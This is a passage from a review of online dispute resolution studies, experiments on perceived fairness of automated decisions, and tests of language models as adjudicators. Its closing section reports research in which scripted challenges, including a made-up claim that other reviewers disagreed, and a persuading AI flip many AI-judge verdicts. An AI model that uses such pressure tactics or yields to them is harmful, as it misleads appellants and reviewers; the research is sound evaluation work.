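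A larger randomised trial, in India, compared only different kinds of online help. Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025), in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, assigned 11,694 people with traffic violations to a chatbot, a recorded phone menu, a human agent on WhatsApp, or one of the first two with the agent as a backup. People with only the chatbot viewed slightly more web pages than people with only the agent and spent about as long on the site. The study uses time on the site to measure the speed of resolution, and concludes that chatbots increase engagement without slowing cases down. But people may leave a website quickly because they have solved the problem or because they have given up, and the trial did not compare how the cases ended.

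### Defaults in an Ohio small claims court

Without randomisation, the next best evidence comes from a court that moved some of its cases online and kept the rest in the ordinary procedure. The municipal court in Columbus, Ohio, did this in October 2016, when it opened a negotiation platform only to people the city was suing for unpaid income tax. More than 40% of the court's small claims ended in default because one side, usually the defendant, did not turn up.

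In *Platform Procedure*, Prescott and Sanchez (2020) expected the platform to reduce defaults by making it cheaper to respond. When $200 is at stake and going to court costs someone $100 in lost wages and childcare, going is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above 50%. Someone with a weaker but reasonable case is better off staying home. The same calculation applies to someone deciding whether to contest an automated refusal.

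They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in tax cases − change in other small claims

The second term removes the effect of anything that affected the whole court, such as a new judge. The method assumes that, without the platform, defaults in both groups would have changed in the same way, apart from any trends the researchers adjust for.

Among closed cases, the default rate fell from 48.8% to 45.4% in tax cases and stayed at 46.7% in other cases. A simple comparison therefore gives a fall of about 3.5 percentage points. Prescott and Sanchez's main estimate is a fall of 14.4 points, because they also adjust for separate trends over time in the two groups. Their estimate drops to 8.8 points when they account for the defendant's gender, neighbourhood income and whether the defendant was a business, which also meant leaving out about a fifth of the cases.

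The two larger estimates are hard to attribute to people using the platform. Defendants tried it in only 134 of 2,205 eligible cases. Of the 1,616 eligible cases that had closed, 90 involved the platform, and 20 of those still ended in default. Even if the other 70 would all have defaulted without the platform, its use would have lowered the default rate by only 4.3 percentage points. Prescott and Sanchez acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that the card about the platform, which the court enclosed with each summons, may have made the court seem more approachable or prompted people to negotiate in other ways. That would resemble the reminder effect in the Harvard trial.

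The researchers adjusted for trends and found that eligible cases took about 14 days longer after the platform opened. This is not necessarily bad, since negotiations take longer than defaults.

Prescott co-founded the company that makes the platform and owns part of it, and Sanchez managed the court's small claims division. They disclose these ties and report many checks on their results. They say they had no reliable measure of whether outcomes were accurate. Some defendants agreed that they owed the tax and wanted only a payment plan, so a settlement instead of a default did not necessarily correct a mistake.

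### Age and race in Michigan traffic cases

Moving cases online might also make outcomes more equal if judges treat people differently when they can see them. Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Eino (2020), in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, tested this in two Michigan district courts with data from about 2012 to 2019. They compared informal hearings, where a driver and a police officer appear before a judge, with cases handled on a platform from the same company as in Ohio. In both procedures, drivers mostly admitted the offence and wanted a smaller fine or fewer points on their licence.

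After the researchers accounted for other differences between cases, outcomes in the face-to-face hearings differed by the driver's age and race but not by gender. The age and race gaps faded online.

The platform changed the procedure as well as what judges could see. A judge at a hearing can ask anything in any order, but online every driver gets the same kinds of questions in writing. An officer or prosecutor then makes a recommendation, and the judge usually picks from a menu of charges and fines. Judges could still see the driver's name, and could find the date of birth and gender in the driving record. The age gap faded even though judges could look up age, so the fixed questions and the menu may matter as much as hiding people's faces. An organisation could adopt fixed questions and a menu for its human reviewers without moving its process online.

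But drivers chose which procedure to use, and this could produce the same pattern. Mentovich and colleagues note that people who want to fight a ticket will not choose the platform, and that young or Black drivers may be more likely to have been ticketed in circumstances they consider unfair, and so more likely to go to court. If judges are less lenient with people who argue, a gap would appear in hearings but not on the platform, even if judges treated similar drivers alike. The researchers tried to limit the problem by excluding formal trials, where people usually deny the offence, but they could not rule it out. Prescott's stake in the company is a further reason to want an independent study.

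The sample also leaves out everyone who paid the ticket without asking for a reduction and everyone who never responded. It therefore cannot show whether an online procedure excludes people who have no internet access or who read English poorly. A fair hearing also cannot undo bias in who gets a ticket.

### A compulsory platform in Texas that few people used

Collin County, near Dallas, required people to negotiate online in a one-year pilot that began in September 2019. The software was Modria, from the company that Colin Rule ran after leaving eBay, though Tyler Technologies owned it by then. Shestowsky and Shack (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases*, followed the cases from filing to resolution:

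| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Filed | 2,148 |
| Defendant answered the claim | 698 |
| Court uploaded the case to the platform | 341 |
| At least one side did something on the platform | 170 |
| Both sides did | 81 |

The largest drop came before anyone could go online, because the court offered the platform only after a defendant had answered the claim. Most defaults happen when defendants do not answer, so the platform had almost no chance of preventing them. The court also lacked email addresses for many defendants who did answer. Only one of the ten survey respondents recalled receiving any information about the compulsory programme.

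Of the 81 cases in which both sides used the platform, 73% ended before trial, a share similar to that of cases that did not use it, both during the pilot and in the year before. Shestowsky and Shack conclude that ODR would probably work as well as in-person mediation if more people used it. That may be optimistic, because the people in those 81 cases were presumably among the most willing to negotiate. Cases that used the platform took an average of 141 days from the defendant's answer to the end of the case, but the pandemic closed the courthouse for part of the pilot, so comparing this average with earlier ones is not very informative.

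The platform made it easier to take part at convenient times, since 72% of activity occurred outside court hours. But it was expensive for what it achieved. The county added $5 to the fee for most civil cases to fund the software. This raised up to $137,590 during the pilot, or about $1,700 for each case in which both sides used the platform. The county had planned to extend the platform to its other courts, which would have spread the cost.

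Shestowsky and Shack could not find any users of the platform to survey, so the evaluation cannot say whether they thought it fair.

### Utah's conflicting figures

Utah began its ODR programme in September 2018 in West Valley City, a suburb of Salt Lake City. Its stated aims included reducing defaults and equalising the burden on first-time and repeat parties, according to ADRIC, a Canadian dispute-resolution institute. Most small claims in Utah concern debts. Under rules published by Utah Courts, a defendant has 14 days to register on the platform or ask for an exemption. If the defendant does neither, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment.

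The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) compares defaults in West Valley City during the two years before the programme began and the nearly two and a half years after. It also describes the case of Samantha Thompson, who fell behind on a payday loan in 2021. Her summons mentioned the platform on the third of five pages and gave a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. She did not notice it and never registered. Four weeks later she owed $671 for the loan and interest plus $324 in costs, and the court ordered the money taken from her wages.

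The default rate rose from 43% to 59%. It rose from 46% to 62% in cases brought by businesses but stayed at about 20% in cases brought by individuals. Five payday lenders filed 83% of all cases. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, defaults fell slightly, from 51% to 46%.

Deno Himonas, the state supreme court justice who led the programme, had reported the opposite. He said in Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* that defaults had fallen from 71% to 54% and that the share of defendants taking part had risen from 14% to 25%. His 54% is close to The Markup's 59% for defaults under the new system. The figures differ mainly on the default rate before the programme, perhaps because they cover different courts, periods or types of case. The Markup's comparison is more convincing because it published its data and method, and because the judge in charge of the West Valley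 City court accepted that the programme had not yet reduced defaults. However, the comparison has no control group and includes the first months of the pandemic.

The official evaluation, by the National Center for State Courts, was more positive. *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) reported that most cases ended five weeks sooner and that fewer of the unresolved cases needed an in-person hearing. But if more people were missing the 14-day deadline, cases may have ended sooner partly because people lost sooner, the reverse of what happened in Ohio.

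Utah knew about the problem with the summons by September 2020. It had asked Butler, Mauet and colleagues to test the system on ordinary people, and their report, *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (2020), found that many struggled to get from the paperwork to the website. They recommended a shorter address, a QR code and clearer instructions. The Markup found that the courts took about a year and a half to make small changes like these, and even then the paperwork did not mention the platform until page three.

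About 36% of defendants in the pilot courts registered, and half of those cases ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal, according to a summary of Butler and colleagues' report by Resolution Systems Institute, a non-profit that studies court mediation. Registering may well help, but defendants who register are also likely to be those most able and willing to deal with the debt.

Changes in defaults differ widely between the courts:

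| Court | What happened if a defendant ignored the platform | Defaults before | Defaults after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Ohio (tax cases) | The ordinary hearing went ahead | 49% | 45% |
| West Valley City, Utah | The plaintiff could ask for a default judgment | 43% | 59% |
| Orem, Utah | The plaintiff could ask for a default judgment | 51% | 46% |
| Collin County, Texas | The case went to trial, since the defendant had already answered | 24% | 18% |

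Most of the fall in Collin County must have had another cause, because defendants saw the platform only after answering. British Columbia's tribunal also recorded a lower default share in small claims over several years, again with no comparison group. Utah's penalty for failing to register, which The Markup found in no other state, is an obvious possible explanation for the rise in West Valley City, but Orem had the same rule.

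### How an easier process can help the stronger side

Lawyers call a party that brings or faces many similar cases a repeat player. Both sides need time to learn a new online system, but a repeat player can spread that time over all its cases. The lender that sued Thompson had already filed 363 cases under the new system in West Valley City. If learning the platform takes three hours, that works out to about 30 seconds per case for the lender, while Thompson would have needed the full three hours for hers.

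Easier procedures also change which cases people bring. Chris Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Markup that a lender might not bother to sue over $300 if an employee has to spend a morning in court, but might if the same employee can file 20 claims from a desk. Brendan McCullagh, the West Valley City judge, doubted that the system had encouraged more claims, because he thought the lenders were suing anyway. The owner of one lender on the platform said that it saves borrowers from missing work or finding a babysitter, and that she had agreed to payment plans of as little as $10 a month. This may be true of the borrowers who log on, but her company's default rate rose from 49% to 65%.

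The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection and Court-Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023) argues against using ODR for debts without strong safeguards. Most debtors have no lawyer and may not know that they have a defence, such as income that is legally protected from seizure. They may not recognise the company suing them if the debt has been sold. A collector's lawyer can pressure debtors in a private chatroom, and someone who settles on a phone at home may not realise that the agreement is binding. The centre wants ODR to be optional, with no penalty for opting out. It also wants creditors to upload proof of the debt before they can file, neutral staff to monitor the chats, and debtors to have time to cancel a settlement.

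David Larson, a law professor who helped New York's courts design a system for credit card debts, replies that critics compare ODR with the wrong alternative. Legal aid lawyers objected to the New York plan, saying that they win when they represent debtors. Larson agrees that lawyers would help but says there will never be enough of them, since only 4% of these debtors have one. According to his slides with Danser, the rest sign a settlement in a courthouse hallway, often with a clause that makes the full debt due if they miss one payment, and a judge with little time to explain the terms approves it. His design would have given them legal information, a list of possible defences and links to free lawyers before they negotiated.

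Larson is right about what most debtors who come to court would otherwise face. His argument is weaker for those who never respond, and West Valley City had more of them after the courts went online. Many of the centre's safeguards would also fit into his design, so the two sides disagree more about whether courts will build a good system than about what it should contain. Utah's delay in fixing a web address supports the sceptics' doubt that courts will build one.

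A system that gets more people to respond may not leave them better off. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) reports that defendants in Utah who take part in a lawsuit often do worse than those who ignore it, because of the state's rules on lawyers' fees and damages. The median debt judgment in Utah's district courts was 32% higher than the original claim. Himonas said that the average settlement on the platform was 5% above the claim, perhaps because it included court fees. A lower default rate is good evidence that more people got a hearing, but judging whether the outcomes were fair also requires knowing what people paid and whether they owed it.

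None of the studies tests whether outcomes were correct. The National Consumer Law Center suggests that courts record settlements as a share of the amount claimed, how many cases end in the consumer's favour, and how often creditors take money from wages or bank accounts. Courts could collect these figures at little cost, and they would show a repeat player's advantage more clearly than defaults do. Finding out who was right would require a random audit that included people who never responded.

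### When the opponent runs the system

Like a payday lender, an organisation that makes automated decisions is a repeat player, but it has more control over the procedure. In Utah the courts wrote the notice, ran the platform and set the deadline, and they wanted fewer defaults. In an internal appeal, the organisation does all of this itself and saves money when people give up. It also sees every appeal, so it can learn which arguments work and settle the strongest cases before they reach an outside reviewer.

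A debtor who does nothing loses by default, and an automated refusal likewise stands unless the applicant contests it. Only 6% of the people in Ohio who were being sued for money used a free platform that the court had told them about, so an appeal button for rejected applicants may also attract few users. However, many of the Ohio defendants could negotiate in person instead, while a rejected job applicant usually has no other way to contest the decision.

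There is little field evidence on individuals who challenge organisations online, partly because such cases have become less common in court. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* notes that personal injury claims, a common way for individuals to sue companies, fell from about 20% of US state civil cases in the mid-1980s to 4%. In most of the online debt and small claims cases studied so far, the organisation brought the case.

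Lawmakers can change who loses when one side does nothing. If default decisions against platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act were binding, a platform that didn't respond would lose, and platforms can spread the cost of responding over thousands of cases. An affected person who fails to use an online form should be offered another way of being heard, such as a phone call, rather than lose the case.

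## Experiments on whether people find automated procedures fair

The courts that moved cases online rarely found out whether people thought the new procedure was fair, partly because few users answered their surveys. Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers usually give people vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, and compare the fairness ratings of groups that read different versions.

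### What makes a procedure feel fair

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge legal procedures and found that people care about how they are treated as well as the result. They describe this treatment in terms of voice, neutrality, respect and trust. Voice is the chance to tell one's side of the story. Neutrality means the decider applies the same rules to everyone and has no stake in the outcome. Respect means the decider treats people as having a view worth considering, and trust is the belief that the decider is honestly trying to get the answer right.

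*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) explains that voice matters because it gives people a chance to influence the result and shows them that they count. People can therefore think a procedure fair even if their arguments changed little, as long as they don't think the hearing was a sham. Explaining the decision also helps, especially for people who lose, because they want to know that the decider considered what they said. People who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept a decision and obey the law. Courts value this, and a company that wants fewer complaints might too.

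Researchers usually measure perceived fairness by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some ask directly whether the procedure was fair, while others ask about trust, control or whether the treatment was appropriate, so a half-point difference does not necessarily mean the same thing across studies.

### A human judge and an algorithm

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man called John Smith. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In March 2021 they repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. These were the average effects on the fairness rating, in points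 on the 7-point scale:

| Change to the story | 2020, three stories | 2021, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Using an algorithm lowered ratings by roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, so ratings of human and algorithmic decisions overlapped heavily. The kind of case made a bigger difference. When a human decided, ratings averaged about 3.6 for the refund story, 4.6 for bail and 5.0 for sentencing. Readers of the refund story may have believed John about the smudge and thought the arbitrator was wrong, in which case their ratings of the procedure partly reflected the result. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly between the three stories, although sentencing requires a moral judgement and the refund depends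 only on the state of a lens.

On average, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised perceived fairness at least as much as the use of an algorithm lowered it. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". An algorithm that offers both can seem about as fair as a human who offers neither, but a human who offers both still seems fairer. For contests over automated decisions, a human who offers neither is often the realistic comparison, because an employee who works through a queue of appeals on paper holds no hearings and may give no reasons.

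In the story, John's hearing consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. This raised ratings about as much as a hearing before a human, which is surprising if people think being heard requires someone to listen. But participants did not take part in the hearing or see the easy-to-follow reasoning. They only read that there was a flowchart anyone could use to retrace the decision.

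Chen and colleagues also tried to explain the gap in the bail experiment, estimating that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. A sense that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and voice for only 2%. This suggests that people might accept AI judges if they thought them more accurate. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of judge, not the beliefs, so the percentages depend on an assumption they could not test: that nothing else affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings.

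### Reasons, including empty ones

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, looked more closely at what kind of reason helps. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a student applying for a master's degree. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. The table gives the gain in fairness from each kind of reason, compared with a letter that gave none:

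| Reason given | Example from the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | You might have had an offer if you had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | The centres you chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

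Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. The gap between human and automated decisions was more than 0.47 points when people were given no reason, a placebo reason or a general rule. It fell to about 0.2 with a counterfactual or causal reason, and was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases. An organisation can therefore gain a good deal of goodwill by explaining individual decisions better, without changing who makes them.

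The placebo result is more troubling. Telling the mother that the office followed the regulations gives her no information, since every office is supposed to do that, yet it made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. In the university case with a human decider, participants rated the placebo as highly as an individual explanation and higher than the actual rule. Meta gave Jasmine Ault much the same kind of reason when it told her that her account "doesn't follow our rules".

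Participants also barely separated the procedure from the outcome. Henning and Langenbach asked them to rate each, and the two ratings correlated at 0.88, so the researchers averaged them. People who call a procedure fair may mostly mean that the decision seemed reasonable.

### A human reviewer who barely looks

Many laws on automated decisions promise a human reviewer, and people seem to find one reassuring. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 people, again using stories about sentencing, bail and arbitration. In some versions, a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Participants found this as fair as a decision by a human judge alone, even when the judge using the algorithm hardly examined the case.

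Knowing that a judge was involved fully reassured White and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals. One possible reason is that people who already distrust the courts take less comfort from a judge's involvement, although the experiments did not test why participants reacted as they did.

The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Colorado's law and the UK regulator's draft guidance both try to rule out token reviews. But if, as the researchers' result suggests, the public doesn't react to the difference between a careful review and a token one, regulators can't count on complaints to reveal which companies conduct token reviews.

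Other experiments have given different answers. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much a machine contributed to decisions in three areas of public policy. Their 1,598 participants rated decisions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated ones as the least fair, partly because they thought the machine was less accurate. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and her colleagues tested whether explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision affected perceived fairness. They found no evidence that human oversight did, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

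These results are hard to reconcile fully. The settings differ, and people may expect a judge in court more than an official behind a routine decision. For courts, the 2026 experiments deserve the most weight because they were large and directly compared careful and minimal review. None of the three offers much evidence that people can tell from the outside whether a human reviewer is doing the job.

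### The right to appeal

Yurrita and her colleagues found that people thought a procedure fairer when they could contest the decision. But an earlier experiment on social media found no such benefit. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios gave people different ways to appeal an automated moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal at all, none of the designs improved people's ratings of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or their own feeling of control.

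The title, a remark about Facebook's power, suggests one explanation. People may think an appeal to an unnamed organisation has a real chance, but most already have an opinion of Facebook and may doubt that it will listen. If so, a company with a bad reputation will gain little from a better form. An outside reviewer might help more, though the experiment did not test one.

In their appeals, people argued that the decision was wrong, but also questioned whether the platform should moderate such content, whether software should do it, and why similar posts had stayed up. A form limited to whether the post broke a particular rule has no place for these arguments. A follow-up, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), asked participants to propose their own designs. It opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name policy.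 He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, but he might have wanted to make either of two different appeals, one to prove that his name was real and the other to object to a policy that treated it as suspicious.

### Accepting a wrong decision

Fewer appeals could mean that people understand a decision better, or that they have given up on a good case. This problem arises in an experiment that University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced in November 2026. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

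ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a 7-point scale, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it reached its recommendation. Respect was the most important link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. This is compatible with the small role of voice in the American experiments, because those examined why people prefer human judges, not why they prefer to get an explanation.

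The announcement presents the fall in appeals as a benefit. It can be one, because appealing takes time and can cost money, and a person who understands why they lost may avoid a hopeless case. But an explanation can also persuade someone to accept a ruling that a reviewer would have overturned. The experiment varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was correct, so it cannot separate the two effects.

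An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reverse every wrong refusal that people contest and no others. Without an explanation, 40% of people contest their refusal, whether or not it was right. A soothing explanation cuts this to 30% in both groups. A useful one lets people check the facts, so only 20% of those with a correct refusal contest it, but 60% of those with a wrong one do.

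| | No explanation | Soothing explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals contested | 360 | 270 | 180 |
| Wrong refusals contested | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Contest rate | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| Overturn rate | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce appeals and might raise satisfaction. The useful one helps 20 more people get money they are owed, but the soothing one leaves ten more without it. An insurer that judged its letters by the number of appeals, or by a survey, could not tell which letter was which. It might even prefer the soothing letter, because successful appeals cost it money.

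The German placebo contained nothing anyone could check and still raised the ratings, which shows that an explanation can soothe people without giving them anything to verify. The causal reason was better because a mother who reads that her chosen centres are full can telephone one of them and ask. But it was also the most persuasive reason on average, and it would presumably have been just as persuasive if the centres had had places, so a specific reason protects people only if they can and do check it.

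*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that researchers have treated explanations as ends in themselves and should judge them by whether they help people contest decisions. Yurrita wants explanations to cover why an organisation built and adopted the system, as well as how the system reached a particular result. That would suit people who object to any use of an algorithm, but a longer explanation could make it harder for a claimant to find the one figure that is wrong.

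Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether an explanation helps people tell wrong decisions from correct ones. They could give each participant a case file and a decision, make half the decisions wrong in a way the file reveals, and vary the explanation. A good explanation would widen the gap between how often people contest wrong decisions and how often they contest correct ones. The same design could test whether a human reviewer's signature discourages people with good cases as much as people with bad ones.

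### People with something to lose

Participants who read about John Smith have nothing of their own at stake, and in the American experiments the question about voice asked them to guess how John felt. People who have actually lost a benefit or an account may be angrier and read the letter more carefully, or may be too worried to read it at all. Saying that you intend to appeal is also easier than appealing. In the UK experiment, the average intention to appeal among participants given no explanation was 5.26 out of 7, while users in the EU contest roughly 1% of platforms' moderation decisions.

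Direct evidence is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to triage, advise on or decide in a UK justice setting. Evaluators had mostly asked the people operating the systems about time saved and their satisfaction with the output.

*Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an online experiment in which a human or an algorithm decided how to redistribute money. More than 60% of participants preferred the algorithm, yet they rated the decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of what was fair. So a survey that asks people whether they would like an AI to decide may not predict what they will think of its decision.

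*Legitimacy and Online Proceedings* (Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, 2023) reports a survey of people in Michigan who had handled real traffic cases online. The survey covered procedural justice, meaning how fairly the court had treated them, and access to justice, meaning whether they could use the court without too much trouble. Both were associated with seeing the court system as legitimate. Procedural justice was the stronger predictor among people with higher incomes, while access to justice was stronger among people with lower incomes.

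Vignettes miss this difference because everyone in them has already reached a decision-maker. For someone who would lose a day's pay by going to court, a plain online form may improve their view of the court more than a sympathetic judge would. The survey shows associations, not causes, and it covered only people who had managed to use the platform. Because human judges decided these cases, the results apply more to the online part of ODR than to automated decisions.

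Attitudes may also have changed since the first of these experiments. Sela (2018), in *Can computers be fair?*, developed a way to measure procedural justice in ODR and compared human and software mediators and arbitrators. The two roles need separate tests because a party can refuse a mediator's proposal but must accept an arbitrator's ruling. Software has improved much since then. *Roles AI is and should be playing in dispute resolution* (2026) cites studies that rated language models highly, compared with humans, for how they chose to intervene as mediators and how they worded their messages. These studies assessed skill, and parties might still object to having a machine as mediator.

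The preference for human deciders appears in the American data from 2020 and 2021, the German paper from 2024 and the experiments published in 2026, so familiarity with AI has evidently not removed it. It is unclear whether the preference has shrunk, because the studies were done in different countries, with different stories and questions. People told in 2020 that an algorithm would hear John's case may also have pictured something unlike the chatbots people use now. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia posted their stories and data online, so another team could ask a new sample of Americans the same questions and measure any change.

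## Tests and first uses of AI as adjudicator

Software has decided simple disputes for years, such as eBay cases in which the buyer failed to pay. Harder disputes require reading and weighing what each side wrote, and language models can now produce a verdict with written reasons in seconds. How many of these decisions an organisation can hand over to a model depends on whether its verdicts are right and hold up when someone argues with them. It also depends on whether a model reviewing another system's decision catches the particular mistakes that system makes.

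### From fixed rules to predicted outcomes

eBay's arbitrators, the employees who ruled on disputes between buyers and sellers, worked from a decision tree, and the company automated the branches that needed no judgement. If tracking information showed that a parcel had not arrived and the seller did not respond, the buyer won. Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, describe two disputes that were too complicated for such rules. One buyer claimed to have received an empty box instead of a BlackBerry phone, and lost because the arbitrator noticed that the same buyer had eight cases open about empty boxes. Another complained that a "large" bag was small, and lost because the seller had listed its exact measurements.

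Arbitrators could resolve only a handful of cases like these an hour. Tsurel and colleagues, three of whom worked at eBay, trained a classifier to predict the rulings, using 72,023 disputes from 2010 to 2019 and 937 pieces of information about each. Its AUC was 0.94, meaning that if one case the buyer won and one the seller won are picked at random, the classifier ranks them in the right order 94% of the time.

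The figure measures agreement with eBay's staff, who may have been wrong. The sample also left out settlements, withdrawals and defaults. The best single predictor was which side escalated the dispute first, ahead of anything in the messages. That helps forecast a ruling, but an arbitrator could hardly give it to the losing side as a reason. A benefits agency that decided appeals by such forecasts would reproduce its past rulings, including any mistakes. Tsurel and colleagues wanted their tool to assist arbitrators, who would still make the final decision.

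### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as a group of students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, with little success.

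A second experiment had similar results. Posner described it in an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. This did not reassure Posner, because law students are also rigid and he doubts anyone would want them as judges.

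I think the results are more encouraging for contests over automated decisions than Posner suggests. Many of these contests depend on applying a rule to a record, and a claimant with an unsympathetic history may be better off with an adjudicator that ignores it. Applying rules strictly fails people whose situations the rules were not written for, but human adjudicators often have no more freedom. The adjudicator who upheld the penalty for the broken-down vehicle in Wales, for example, had no power to take the breakdown into account.

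AI models also gave significantly less varied sentences than human judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases. The study had no correct sentences to compare these with, so it used the judges' average. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) has a similar limit, because it measured how often five models agreed with the official rulings in 259 real disputes about how bets on the site Polymarket should pay out.

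Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested language models against known answers. They took real contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one that set out what would happen after some event. They then described such an event and asked ordinary people, lawyers and language models to predict the missing term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

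Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, though that was still better than any human group. People with unusual circumstances are probably overrepresented among the people software misjudges, so an AI reviewer may face a harder mix of cases than an average test contains.

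The weakest result comes from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the models averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. One judge said of an answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The study appeared in November 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The study also had a language model grade the exam answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades, which is a concern for any plan to have one AI system check another.

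Models have also compared well with human mediators, but that matters less here, since a user and a platform often have little to negotiate.

### Changing the wording, and arguing back

A fair adjudicator should give the same answer when someone asks the same question in different words. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items and found that rewording the request made them agree less with their own earlier verdicts on all four kinds of task. The effect was large enough to matter in practice on two of the four tasks.

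The problem persists in recent models. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, on Korean customer-support conversations, using the same rules written in Korean and in English. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Between models from different companies, it was 0.71 with the English rules and 0.55 with the Korean ones. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64 but did not close the gap.

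In 36 of the cases, the customer referred only indirectly to a circumstance that fell under an exception. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts were based on a literal reading of the customer's words. An appellant who writes "I was in hospital all of March" without mentioning the medical exemption could therefore win or lose depending on which model the organisation bought.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, examined what happens when someone argues with an AI judge's verdict, as appellants do. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged mostly borderline cases, such as whether a message was toxic. Trivial changes to the request altered only 2 to 9% of verdicts. A made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed immediately changed about 27%. When another AI model argued against the verdict for ten turns, adapting its case as it went, about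 half of the verdicts had changed by the end.

Under scripted challenges, 56 to 63% of these changes moved away from the right answer, and under the AI persuader 70% did. The figures show that pressure lowered accuracy, but not that the models were especially susceptible to bad arguments. A judge that starts out right 80% of the time and changes its mind at random would move away from the right answer in 80% of its changes. The challengers also argued against every verdict, right or wrong, whereas real appellants with a strong case should have better material.

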